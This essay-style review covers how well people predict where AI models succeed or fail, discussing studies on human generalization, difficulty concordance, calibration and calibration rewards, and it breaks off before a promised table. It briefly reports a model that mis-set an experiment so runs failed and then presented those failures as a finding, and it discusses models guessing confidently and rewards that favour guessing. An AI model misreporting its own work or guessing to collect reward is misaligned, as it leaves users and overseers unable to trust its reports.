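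People choose which questions to give a model based on what they believe about it. Let b(x | f) be the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly. In the simplest case, they give the model every question for which this probability exceeds some threshold, like the 0.75 that followed from Bansal and colleagues' payoffs. After the person sees the model answer another question, x′, their belief becomes b(x | x′, f), which is the human generalization function in symbols. If x′ seems unrelated to x, the belief doesn't change.

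One model dominates another if it is right wherever the other is right, so it scores at least as well on any fixed test. Vafa and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails when people choose what to ask each model. If people ask the dominating model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right, the dominating model scores 0 and the weaker one scores 1. The proof covers every pair in which the dominating model gets at least one question wrong and the weaker model gets at least one right. But it relies on a contrived choice of questions, so we can't infer from it how often the reversal happens in practice.

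Their example is more realistic. One model answers every arithmetic question correctly but gets nothing else right. A broader model also answers every question on multivariable calculus, but fails on single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The user correctly concludes that the first model can only do arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the broader model can do all mathematics, perhaps after seeing it solve a multivariable problem.

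Suppose the user has ten questions of each kind. As before, a correct answer earns 1, a mistake loses 1, and a user who works alone is always right but earns only 0.5.

| | Arithmetic-only model | Broader model, user trusts it with everything | Broader model, user knows its boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 30 questions | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Questions the user gives it | 10 | 30 | 20 |
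| Accuracy on those questions | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Total payoff, including the user's own work | 20 | 10 | 25 |

Vafa and colleagues compare average error on the questions the user hands over, and the broader model does worse by that measure. This alone is a weak objection, since the broader model also supplies twice as many correct answers. Whether it is the worse choice depends on the payoffs. If λ is the loss from doing a task oneself and β is the loss from a mistake, the misjudged broader model is better only if λ > (1 + β)/2. A user who finds the work very tedious and doesn't much mind mistakes should prefer it, even with mistaken beliefs about what it can do.

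The framework simplifies how people learn by studying beliefs after a single observed answer and pooling them across people, though real users see many answers and differ from one another. Vafa and colleagues suggest that Bayes' rule could extend the single-answer beliefs to several answers under certain assumptions, which they leave for others to test. They also expect the function to change as people get used to language models.

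### Predicting success separately from doing the task

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* starts with the predictor rather than the user's choice of questions. It separates the "base" problem, such as driving a car to the mountains, from the "alt" problem of estimating whether the drive will succeed. A predictor for the alt problem needs only the facts about the road, the weather and the car that correlate with success. It doesn't have to be able to drive.

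The paper's six imaginary driving systems all have an average performance of 62.5%, but they show why the alt problem can be easy or hard. Suppose each trip either succeeds (1) or fails (0). The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A predictor that knows only the average will forecast 62.5% for every trip and score 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23, on all six systems. A simple formula that takes windingness, fog or both as inputs does much better on four of the systems but helps little on the last two.

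The paper defines the unpredictability of a system as the best score that any predictor in a given family can achieve. In its simpler form, this is

Q = min E[S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)], over all predictors p̂ in the family F_b.

p̂ is the predictor's forecast of the outcome V, given the task i, the system s and the user u. v is the actual outcome, and S is a scoring rule such as the Brier score. The subscript b is a budget that limits the predictor's data, computing power or number of inputs, so how predictable a system is depends on the predictor's budget. Some error may remain however large the budget is. If an outcome happens at random 70% of the time, even a forecaster who knows this probability gets an average Brier score of 0.21.

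A system that often fails can still be useful inside its "validity envelope", the largest set of cases in which it performs well enough and a predictor can forecast its performance accurately enough. For a driving system that often fails on bends, the envelope is roughly the set of straight roads.

The predictor can be a person, the system itself (through its stated confidence) or a separate program trained on records of success and failure. The paper describes one such program that predicted the success of GPT-3 models on data-tidying tasks. Rejecting the tasks it gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers.

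In another case, researchers predicted which agents would succeed at navigation tasks in a virtual arena. Forecasts based on the average success rate of all agents had a Brier score of 0.248. Using each agent's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176, and adding three task features, including the reward's size and distance, lowered it to 0.154. Most of the improvement came from knowing how often each agent succeeded overall, rather than from identifying which tasks it could do.

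### A working definition

Legible competence is predictability when the predictor is a person and the budget is a few observed answers. To measure it, researchers have to specify the version of the model, the group of people, the range of tasks and the number n of sample answers. They show each person n answers, along with whether each was right, and then ask how likely the model is to do a new task correctly. The legibility error is

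Lₙ(f) = E[(b(x | Dₙ, f) − t(x, f(x)))²],

where Dₙ is the set of sample answers and the average runs over people, samples and new tasks. A model has legible competence, for that group and that range of tasks, to the extent that this error is low when n is small.

Someone who knows only the model's average accuracy, a, has an error of a(1 − a), which is a natural baseline. In the mathematics example, the user who trusts the broader model with everything has an error of 0.33. If they had used only the model's average accuracy of two thirds, instead of their own inference, their error would have been 0.22. The user of the arithmetic-only model has an error of zero.

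The test should include tasks that people would choose not to give the model. Otherwise it would miss under-reliance, where the model could have done work that people kept for themselves. People should also state their beliefs before they see the new answer, a lesson from the tea-making study.

The results also depend on how researchers pick the sample answers. A random sample shows what users would learn from ordinary use. If the developer chooses the examples, as with Huang and colleagues' car, the results show how well users can be taught about the model, but the developer could also pick examples that flatter it.

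A model's errors can change from one version to the next. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a user's mental model, in its simplest form, as a function that marks whether they trust the AI on each input. Users build that mental model over many interactions, and an update that changes where the AI makes errors can immediately make it wrong, even if the new version is more accurate.

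### Properties that are easy to confuse with it

A program may be able to predict a model's failures even when the model's competence is not legible to its users. According to Mineault and colleagues, people find it difficult to predict what a model can do, while programs that forecast whether other programs will succeed have improved notably. A forecasting program can use thousands of past results and patterns that no user would notice. Its forecast helps a user only if it reaches them in time.

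Reliability is how often a model is right. A fairly reliable model can still fail where nobody expects it to, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites an agent in a virtual arena that was more accurate than a rival but much harder to predict. Even a flawless model isn't necessarily legible. A computer can predict its success by always forecasting "correct", but people may still doubt it. If they give it a 60% chance of success on every task, its legibility error is 0.16. *Perceived Robot Capability* (Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2015) studied robot speed and speech and found that people sometimes missed real improvements and sometimes inferred further improvements that didn't exist.

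Explainability concerns why a system produced a particular output, usually after the fact. If a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, a good explanation may help engineers repair the robot, but the customer would rather have known beforehand to send the parcel another way. An explanation makes competence more legible only if it helps people decide whether to rely on the system for the next task.

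Checkability also matters after the model has answered. Anyone can check a proposed route through a maze by tracing it, even without knowing which mazes the model can solve. Prover-verifier games aim for checkability by training a model to write solutions that a weaker model can verify. Calibration differs from legible competence because it concerns the confidence the model states rather than the confidence a person forms.

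People also don't have to predict what the model will write. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that a robot whose goal is clear can still move unpredictably, for example by suddenly changing its route. Similarly, an editor may be confident that a model will write a good headline without being able to guess it, and an editor who could guess it would have little use for the model.

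### Hard cases

A model that always fails has a legibility error close to zero once people have seen enough failures to expect nothing else. The definition correctly classes this model as legible, but a low error has no value without some competence. With the payoffs used above, a user with perfect foresight averages 0.5 + 0.5a, where a is the model's accuracy. If the model never succeeds, that average is 0.5, the same as having no model. Developers who report the legibility error should therefore report accuracy beside it, because training for low error alone could make the model useless.

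*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers can't make a system's failures predictable just by keeping the system simple. For example, anyone can predict the output of an email filter that labels every message "not spam" after a minute of using it. But the filter is wrong exactly when a message is spam, so a user who wants to know where it fails has to identify the spam themselves. The paper uses a similar classifier to make its case.

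Whether a model that refuses everything is legible depends on how researchers score refusals. If they counted every refusal as correct because the model had said nothing false, this model would have perfect accuracy but be useless. A refusal should count as a task not done, which makes the model equivalent to one that always fails, except that it never misleads its user. Selective refusal is harder to judge. A model that declined exactly the questions it would have got wrong would never give a wrong answer, but its refusals might follow no pattern a person could learn. Someone asking one question at a time would lose little, but someone who left it 200 invoices to process overnight could not predict how many it would leave undone.

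Some boundaries are simple to state but very hard to guess. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a user study in which researchers gave AI players of a battle game hidden flaws. One AI stopped attacking and only walked towards the enemy whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left quadrant and its own side had an odd number of Marines. If odd and even numbers are equally common, a person watching would see it fail about half the time when an enemy was in that corner, and could easily blame bad luck. Someone who knew the rule could lure enemies out of the corner first. One sentence describing the rule therefore makes the AI's competence legible when watching a few games would not. Researchers can measure how much such a description helps by comparing the legibility error with and without it.

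People generalize from examples partly by similarity, not only by the simplest rule that fits. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of psychology experiments for comparing people with AI models, includes a game in which players see a few numbers from a hidden set and judge which others belong. Given 15, 39 and 35, only 18% of participants thought 41 was likely to belong. Three leading models said yes every time, because all the numbers are odd. People also considered how close 41 was to the examples, which are in the teens and thirties. There were only 11 participants, and the researchers picked this case because people and models disagreed so strongly. But if people judge a model's abilities in the same way, they will expect it to succeed on tasks that resemble its past successes, even when a simpler rule describes where it actually succeeds.

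If only a trained auditor can predict a model's failures, its competence is legible to auditors but not to the public. A hospital that employs such an auditor might reasonably use the model on the cases the auditor approves, but a patient using it at home would not have that protection. If the auditor's knowledge went into a warning that patients saw before asking, researchers would have to test the model and the warning together, by asking patients to predict where the model will fail.

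## How people judge what a model can do, and how often they are wrong

Seeing a language model get one question right or wrong usually doesn't change what people expect of it on another. Vafa and colleagues found this in the survey they used to estimate the human generalization function. They recruited paid participants through the website Prolific and drew 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, on subjects from law and literature to logic. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers never named a model, so participants couldn't go by its reputation.

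In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most estimates did not change. To collect fewer unchanged estimates, the researchers ran the main survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and they drew most of the next stage's pairs from the tenth that BERT ranked highest. They collected 18,972 examples, of which 18,480 are single responses and 492 are test pairs with at least eight responses each.

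BERT learned to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs fairly well, with an AUC of 0.81 on the test pairs. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that BERT gives a higher score to a random pair that changed people's beliefs than to a random pair that did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A formula that used only whether the first answer was right had an AUC of 0.60, and adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised it to 0.69. The 0.81 probably overstates how well BERT would do on typical pairs. Two thirds of the test pairs came from the 1% that an earlier version of BERT had rated most likely to change beliefs, and the rest came from the 1% it had rated least likely. Pairs in between would be harder to tell apart.

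Errors changed people's minds more often than successes did. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that people would revise their beliefs if the first answer was wrong, and 32% if it was right. These figures don't measure how far people revised their beliefs. In one prediction, a correct answer to a simple question about colour would hardly affect people's expectations for a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer would make them doubt the model's chemistry.

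### Judging AI by what people find hard

If a person can't name a colour, it is sensible to doubt that they know much chemistry. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call applying such reasoning to machines "human projection". In their account, people assume that a system has a single level of ability and that the tasks people find hard are hard for it too. They therefore infer low ability when it fails an easy task and high ability when it passes a hard one, but infer little when it fails a hard task or passes an easy one.

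Researchers tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the questions right, compared with 67% for people, and its errors were not correlated with how difficult the questions were for people. The best forecast of its success would therefore have been about the same for every question.

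Participants instead lowered their forecast by 6.5 points for a randomly chosen person and by 3.2 points for ChatGPT when the share of people failing a question was 10 percentage points higher. They evidently knew that ChatGPT was different from a person, but they adjusted for only about half the difference. As the theory predicts, they also revised their forecasts after seeing ChatGPT answer another question, lowering them most after it failed an easy question and raising them most after it answered a hard one correctly.

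Believing that an AI has a single level of ability also makes it hard to divide work between people and AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after they have seen evidence against it. To measure the consequences, Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants 60 mathematics questions, one at a time, and asked them to assign each to a human or an AI. Half the questions came from an easy set and half from a hard set, marked by colour. After each choice, participants learned whether the human or AI they had picked answered correctly.

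| | Human success rate | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy set | 78% | 66% |
| Hard set | 23% | 66% |

The best policy is to give the easy questions to humans and the hard ones to the AI. After 60 rounds of feedback, participants made a final choice of who would answer ten more questions from each set. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chat assistant, 34% of the 59 participants gave it all 20 questions and 55% found the best policy. When the researchers made it seem less like a person by describing it as a neutral "black box", only 15% of 58 participants gave it all 20 and 73% found the best policy. Giving the AI every question yields 13.2 correct answers on average, only slightly fewer than the 14.4 from the best policy. The researchers had also chosen the success rates to tempt people into over-reliance, so the 34% is not an estimate of how common the mistake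 is elsewhere.

### Errors on easy questions

Human projection, or judging a model as if it were a person, works quite well when the model's errors fall on the tasks that people consider hard, a property called difficulty concordance. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) measured this property in 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. Some had only been pretrained, while others had also been trained to follow instructions through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

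The researchers used five kinds of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and transforming information, for example by shortening the talks in a conference timetable. They phrased each task in 15 ways that a real user might. In a first study, they asked people how difficult they expected the questions to be, then looked for simple features that tracked those expectations, such as the number of letters in an anagram. They used these features to give every question a difficulty score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores about 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" into "quoting" scores about 50.

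Zhou and colleagues found that models were more likely to get a question wrong if it was harder for humans, except on addition in the BLOOM family. This differs from Dreyfuss and Raux's result, perhaps because Zhou and colleagues covered a much wider range of difficulty, from three-letter anagrams to graduate chemistry. People who expect a model to do worse on harder questions are therefore often right about the direction.

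People could not assume that the models would answer easy questions correctly. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easy ones. The one exception was its science answers, which were almost perfect up to medium difficulty. The earliest models were so weak that they were easy to judge. They failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody used them for addition. Once a model can add 50-digit numbers, people start to use it as a calculator and don't expect it to get 3,913 + 92 wrong.

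The later models also gave wrong answers where the earlier ones had given none. Zhou and colleagues sorted every response as correct, incorrect or "avoidant", which covers both refusals and text that doesn't answer the question. Avoidance fell sharply from the earliest GPT-3 models onwards and almost disappeared in GPT-4, replaced by both correct and incorrect answers. Much of the early avoidance was rambling rather than an admission of ignorance, so the older models were not more honest. But users can see at once that a rambling reply is useless, whereas they can mistake a plausible wrong answer for a correct one. The models also didn't avoid difficult questions much more often than easy ones, so a refusal didn't show that a question was beyond the model's ability.

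Checking the answers did not reliably make up for this. In a second study, Zhou and colleagues showed participants the models' outputs and asked whether each was correct, incorrect or avoidant, or whether they were unsure. Participants often accepted wrong answers as correct, even on questions they could see were difficult. The rate of this mistake was low only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. Most participants were not experts, and a chemist would presumably have caught more of the chemistry errors.

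These results describe models from 2020 to 2023, none of which used tools or the long step-by-step reasoning that is now common. Models are much more reliable on easy tasks today, as Kelly and colleagues' tests of elementary tasks showed, but a user who has watched a model succeed 30 times in a row has less reason to look for the errors that remain. Zhou and colleagues proposed training models for difficulty concordance.

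### Stronger models and false confidence

Vafa and colleagues asked whether people's expectations fit stronger models better than weaker ones. They compared eight models on 500 random pairs of questions. For each pair, they used BERT to estimate b, the probability a person would give to the model getting the second question right after seeing its answer to the first. The score was b if the model got the second question right and α(1 − b) if it got it wrong, where α is the weight on mistakes. They divided the total by the highest possible total, so that a person with perfect foresight would score 1.

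Each α corresponds to a user who relies on a model only when confidence is above α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The table gives the scores of four of the models.

| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

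GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models when mistakes were penalized lightly and the worst when they were penalized most heavily. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. The reason is that BERT's estimate depended on the text of the two questions and on whether the first answer was right. A stronger model gets the first question right more often, which raises expectations for the second even when the model will get it wrong. In one case, survey participants who saw Llama-2 (70B) track a footballer through a series of position swaps became more confident that it could do the same in a nearly identical problem, which it got wrong.

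The reversal in the rankings is much weaker evidence than it appears. GPT-4 was still the best of the eight at the 90% threshold, and at 99% it trailed Alpaca, a far weaker model, by only 0.013. At that threshold, the score is close to the average of 1 − b over the questions a model got wrong. Scores of 0.38 and 0.39 therefore mean that BERT gave those questions, on average, a slightly above 60% chance of success for both models. By this measure, people would have been about equally overoptimistic about every model's failures. The score also gives partial credit and blame in proportion to b, although a user who required 99% confidence would not have handed over a question they thought had a 62% chance of success.

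GPT-4's lead at the 50% threshold may not reflect better expectations either. Suppose a person gave every model a 62% chance of answering each question correctly. A model that was right 80% of the time would score 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.2 = 0.57, and one that was right 35% of the time would score 0.46. These are close to the scores of GPT-4 and Alpaca, even though this person knows nothing about which questions either model gets wrong.

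### Benchmark scores and real work

People choosing a model can also consult its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The research group Epoch AI combines many of these scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A programmer who went by the overall index would therefore have picked the weaker model for programming.

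Epoch's staff also tested models on their own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results against the standard they expect of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average in the first round. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard in the second round, in November 2026, not even the two that led the index.

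The first-round failures were hard to predict from the models' strengths. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that job. But when asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, it crammed in far too much information. Hong and colleagues did find one pattern that a user could learn: the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that call for judgement. Because the tasks all come from one organisation, they show that a high index score can hide such differences, but not how large they are in other jobs.

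Gans turns his bridge comparison into a rule for a user who has only an average to go by. The pylons become points on a line of tasks where the AI knows the correct answer. Averaged over a gap of length X between two such points, its expected squared error is X/6. Using the AI on a task is worth

1 − (expected squared error)/q,

where q is higher when mistakes matter less, and not using it is worth 0.

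Suppose there are ρ known points per unit of distance, scattered at random. The average gap is then 1/ρ, but the gap around a random task averages 2/ρ, because a random task is more likely to fall in a long gap. The average error a user meets is therefore (2/ρ)/6 = 1/(3ρ), and a user who can't see the gaps should adopt the AI only if q is at least that large. With ρ = 1 and q = 0.25, using the average gap gives a payoff of 1 − (1/6)/0.25 ≈ +0.33 per task, but the true payoff is 1 − (1/3)/0.25 ≈ −0.33.

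The factor of two would disappear if a benchmark sampled tasks in the same proportions as users do, because the benchmark would then include the long gaps as often as users encounter them. Gans uses the model to explain how an average can mislead, but has no data on real users or benchmarks to measure how much it does in practice.

### Learning a boundary from experience

People can learn where a system fails if they get enough practice and its failures follow a simple, consistent rule. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects of various shapes, sizes and colours on an assembly line were defective. The player could accept Marvin's verdict, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button to get the correct answer for no reward. On average, accepting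 made money only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers decided at random which objects were defective, so players could not judge for themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin made mistakes.

In one player's game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After an early loss, she learned to override Marvin on small red circles. She then lost money on small blue circles several times before she began overriding Marvin on those too, and later she made another mistake on a small red one. She didn't put the two lessons together until about halfway through the game, after which she played perfectly.

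Players earned less when the rule was more complex. They did better when Marvin failed only on objects that were red and square than when it also failed on objects that were small and round. They also did worse when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible rules to consider. Gans similarly argues from theory that even a sophisticated user learns slowly where an AI is reliable if its tasks vary in many ways or its reliability changes abruptly between similar tasks.

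Bansal and colleagues then made Marvin's errors less consistent. The last two columns below give the average number of cents from accepting his verdict, calculated from the payoffs.

| Chance of error when the rule applies | Chance of error otherwise | Accepting when the rule applies | Accepting otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 | +4 |
| 85% | 0% | −13 | +4 |
| 70% | 0% | −10 | +4 |
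| 85% | 15% | −13 | +1 |

In the first three conditions, the share of players making the best choice eventually rose to 100%, though inconsistency made it harder for them to learn when to trust Marvin. In the last condition, the share stayed near 50%. Marvin now made occasional mistakes on objects that the rule did not cover, so a loss no longer meant that the player had met the kind of object to avoid. The payoffs may also explain part of this result. Even a player who knew the rule would have gained only 1 cent on average by accepting, at the risk of losing 16, and could reasonably have declined.

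Each condition had only 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This may also have removed some who tried and failed to learn, so the real learning rates could be lower. The game was also far simpler than the range of tasks a chat assistant handles. Bansal and colleagues nonetheless recommend that developers consider how simple and consistent a system's errors are when they choose between models, and sometimes accept slightly lower accuracy to get simpler, more consistent errors.

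Learning was much harder in a more realistic game. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* reports a study of people who had spent 50 to 100 hours playing StarCraft 2. The AI players in the study had hidden flaws, such as the one involving an odd number of Marines. The researchers found no evidence that participants understood the AI better or played significantly better with it until they received explanations of its behaviour. Before that, many described the AI as if it were a person, saying it was "scared of the big enemies" or got overwhelmed. Some dismissed it after a few bad failures, although it failed in only about a third of the rounds. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way.

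The same paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one with complicated behaviour. The researchers did not test this, because they compared the same kind of AI with and without explanations rather than a simple AI with a complex one. In Bansal and colleagues' game, people earned more when the AI's errors followed simpler patterns. This gives the idea some support, but the game did not compare a less accurate AI with a more accurate one.

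### How people react to errors

People also judge an AI by how strange its mistakes are. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a parenting website's chatbot, which sometimes misunderstands questions. They collected pairs of real conversations in which the user asked the same thing in different words and Dewey gave a useless answer both times, but one answer was a more understandable mistake than the other. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is no help, but it is closer than advice on baby food.

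The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents either the understandable mistakes or the strange ones. Trust fell 75% further in the group that saw the strange ones. At the end, 39% of that group chose a link to Dewey over one to parenting articles, and only 1.3% went on to use Dewey, compared with 49% and 3.3% in the other group. Parents had rated the answers in each pair as equally useless, and most of Dewey's answers are very helpful, so the strange mistakes put people off a chatbot that would probably have helped them.

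It seems to follow that errors on easy tasks should put people off more than errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* with 577 US adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then saw new diagrams and bid on each for the chance to have the tool draw it from their own instructions, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, a person who cares only about average winnings should bid exactly what the chance is worth to them, which is 25 cents if they think the tool is 50% likely to succeed.

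Average bids fell from 27 cents after the tool made one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen it fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Bids also fell less than the tool's record justified. Based on the success rates they had watched, participants should have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. The low bids after one error look like under-reliance, but participants may have doubted their own instructions more than they doubted the tool, or disliked the risk of paying for nothing.

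Anthis and colleagues suggest that people don't mind an unusual pattern of errors as long as it is clear. People rely on calculators without hesitation, though a calculator is nothing like a person, because they know what it does. In the diagram experiment, the failures were all at one end of a simple scale and participants saw them in order, so the pattern was easy to spot. Dewey's misunderstandings had no such pattern. The researchers propose testing this by scattering the errors at random or tying them to something obscure, such as unusual characters in the labels.

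The average bid may also hide what people learned. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, and their average would hardly change. Participants' general expectations of how useful AI would be to them did differ significantly depending on which kind of error they had seen. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, while people who followed the subject more closely did not.

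## How legibility differs from honesty about uncertainty

A model that honestly states how sure it is of each answer can help people who misjudge it decide which answers to check, but they may still be unable to tell which tasks it will do correctly. For example, if a chat assistant put "95%" beside a sound answer about a tenancy contract and "40%" beside a shaky one, a user could decide which to check without having learned where the assistant tends to fail. A model can also be easy to predict without giving any confidence figures.

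### Calibration, discrimination and sincerity

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80% to 90%. In each bin b they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and they average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers n_b out of a total of N:

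ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|.

Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (ties count as half).

Suppose a model answers 100 history questions. It gets 45 of the 50 about famous events right, but 15 of the 50 about obscure ones. The table compares three ways it could state its confidence. The last column uses the same payoffs as before (a = 1, λ = 0.5, β = 1). With these payoffs, the user accepts answers with at least 75% confidence and answers the rest alone.

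| Stated confidence | ECE | AUC | User's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 (user ignores the model) |
| 90% on famous events, 30% on obscure ones | 0 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 99% on famous events, 90% on obscure ones | 0.345 | 0.81 | 0.20 |

A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the figure gives the user no reason to treat one answer differently from another. If the model instead states 99% on the questions where it does better and 90% on the rest, the user accepts every answer and does worse than with no model. A user who noticed that answers marked 90% were right only 30% of the time could correct for that, but couldn't correct the constant 60% because it is the same for every question.

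A model's stated confidence is sincere if it matches the estimate that the model's own computation produces. A stated 90% for the obscure events is insincere if that estimate was 30%, and sincere but mistaken if the estimate was also 90%. The user sees the same text in both cases. Researchers can partly tell them apart by reading the probability that the model assigns to its answer, though this is only one way to measure the internal estimate.

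### The argument that honesty is enough

It is tempting to argue that people already know when to trust an honest, calibrated model, so its competence must be legible. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The model's estimates of its chance of being right are calibrated.
2. The estimates differ enough between right and wrong answers to tell them apart.
3. The model states its estimates sincerely.
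4. People understand the statements correctly.
5. The statements arrive before people have to decide whether to use the model.

If all five were true, a user would have a good value of p for every decision and need to know little else about the competence boundary. The short version of the argument includes only calibration and sincerity.

### Confidence and guessing in current models

Calibration is still imperfect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found in preregistered tests that commercially available models were, on average, more confident than accurate. They were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A user who relied on their stated confidence would accept too many answers to hard questions and redo some easy work unnecessarily.

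Abstention is a cruder signal, since the model either answers or declines. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), an article by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%, both at their maximum effort setting. Astra also answered more of the questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, so a model can rank near the top on accuracy and still guess often.

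The 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions Astra didn't get right, not among all the answers it gave. Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, answers 59% of the other 40 wrongly, and declines the rest. It then gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 times, so 71% of the answers it gives are correct. If the same model, with the same knowledge, guessed on only 10% of those 40, it would give 4 wrong answers. Then 94% of its answers would be correct, and a user could rely on them far more safely.

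A low guessing rate doesn't mean that a model knows much, either. In September 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* was 1%, and it belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. (Developers can also train a model to decline whole categories of task, which changes the competence boundary itself.)

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Models guess partly because ordinary reinforcement learning rewards it. With automatic checks, a correct answer typically earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. To remove this incentive, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

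R = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses q².

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q².

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p. With p = 0.3, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, while stating 90% loses 0.27. At q = p the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

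The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier score. Under the Brier score alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and receive a perfect score. Some other scoring rules can still favor deliberate mistakes when combined with the reward for correctness. For example, the logarithmic score adds log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. An answer with an even chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward works with the Brier score and with other scoring rules whose penalties are suitably bounded.

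The researchers tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. For one set of experiments, they trained it on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had too little information to be sure. They also tested the trained models on six other datasets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

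The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning and with three ways of estimating confidence after ordinary training. The classifier is a second language model trained to predict whether an answer is right. The probe is a simple formula that makes the same prediction from the first model's internal activity. The answer probability is the average probability the first model gave to the tokens of its answer.

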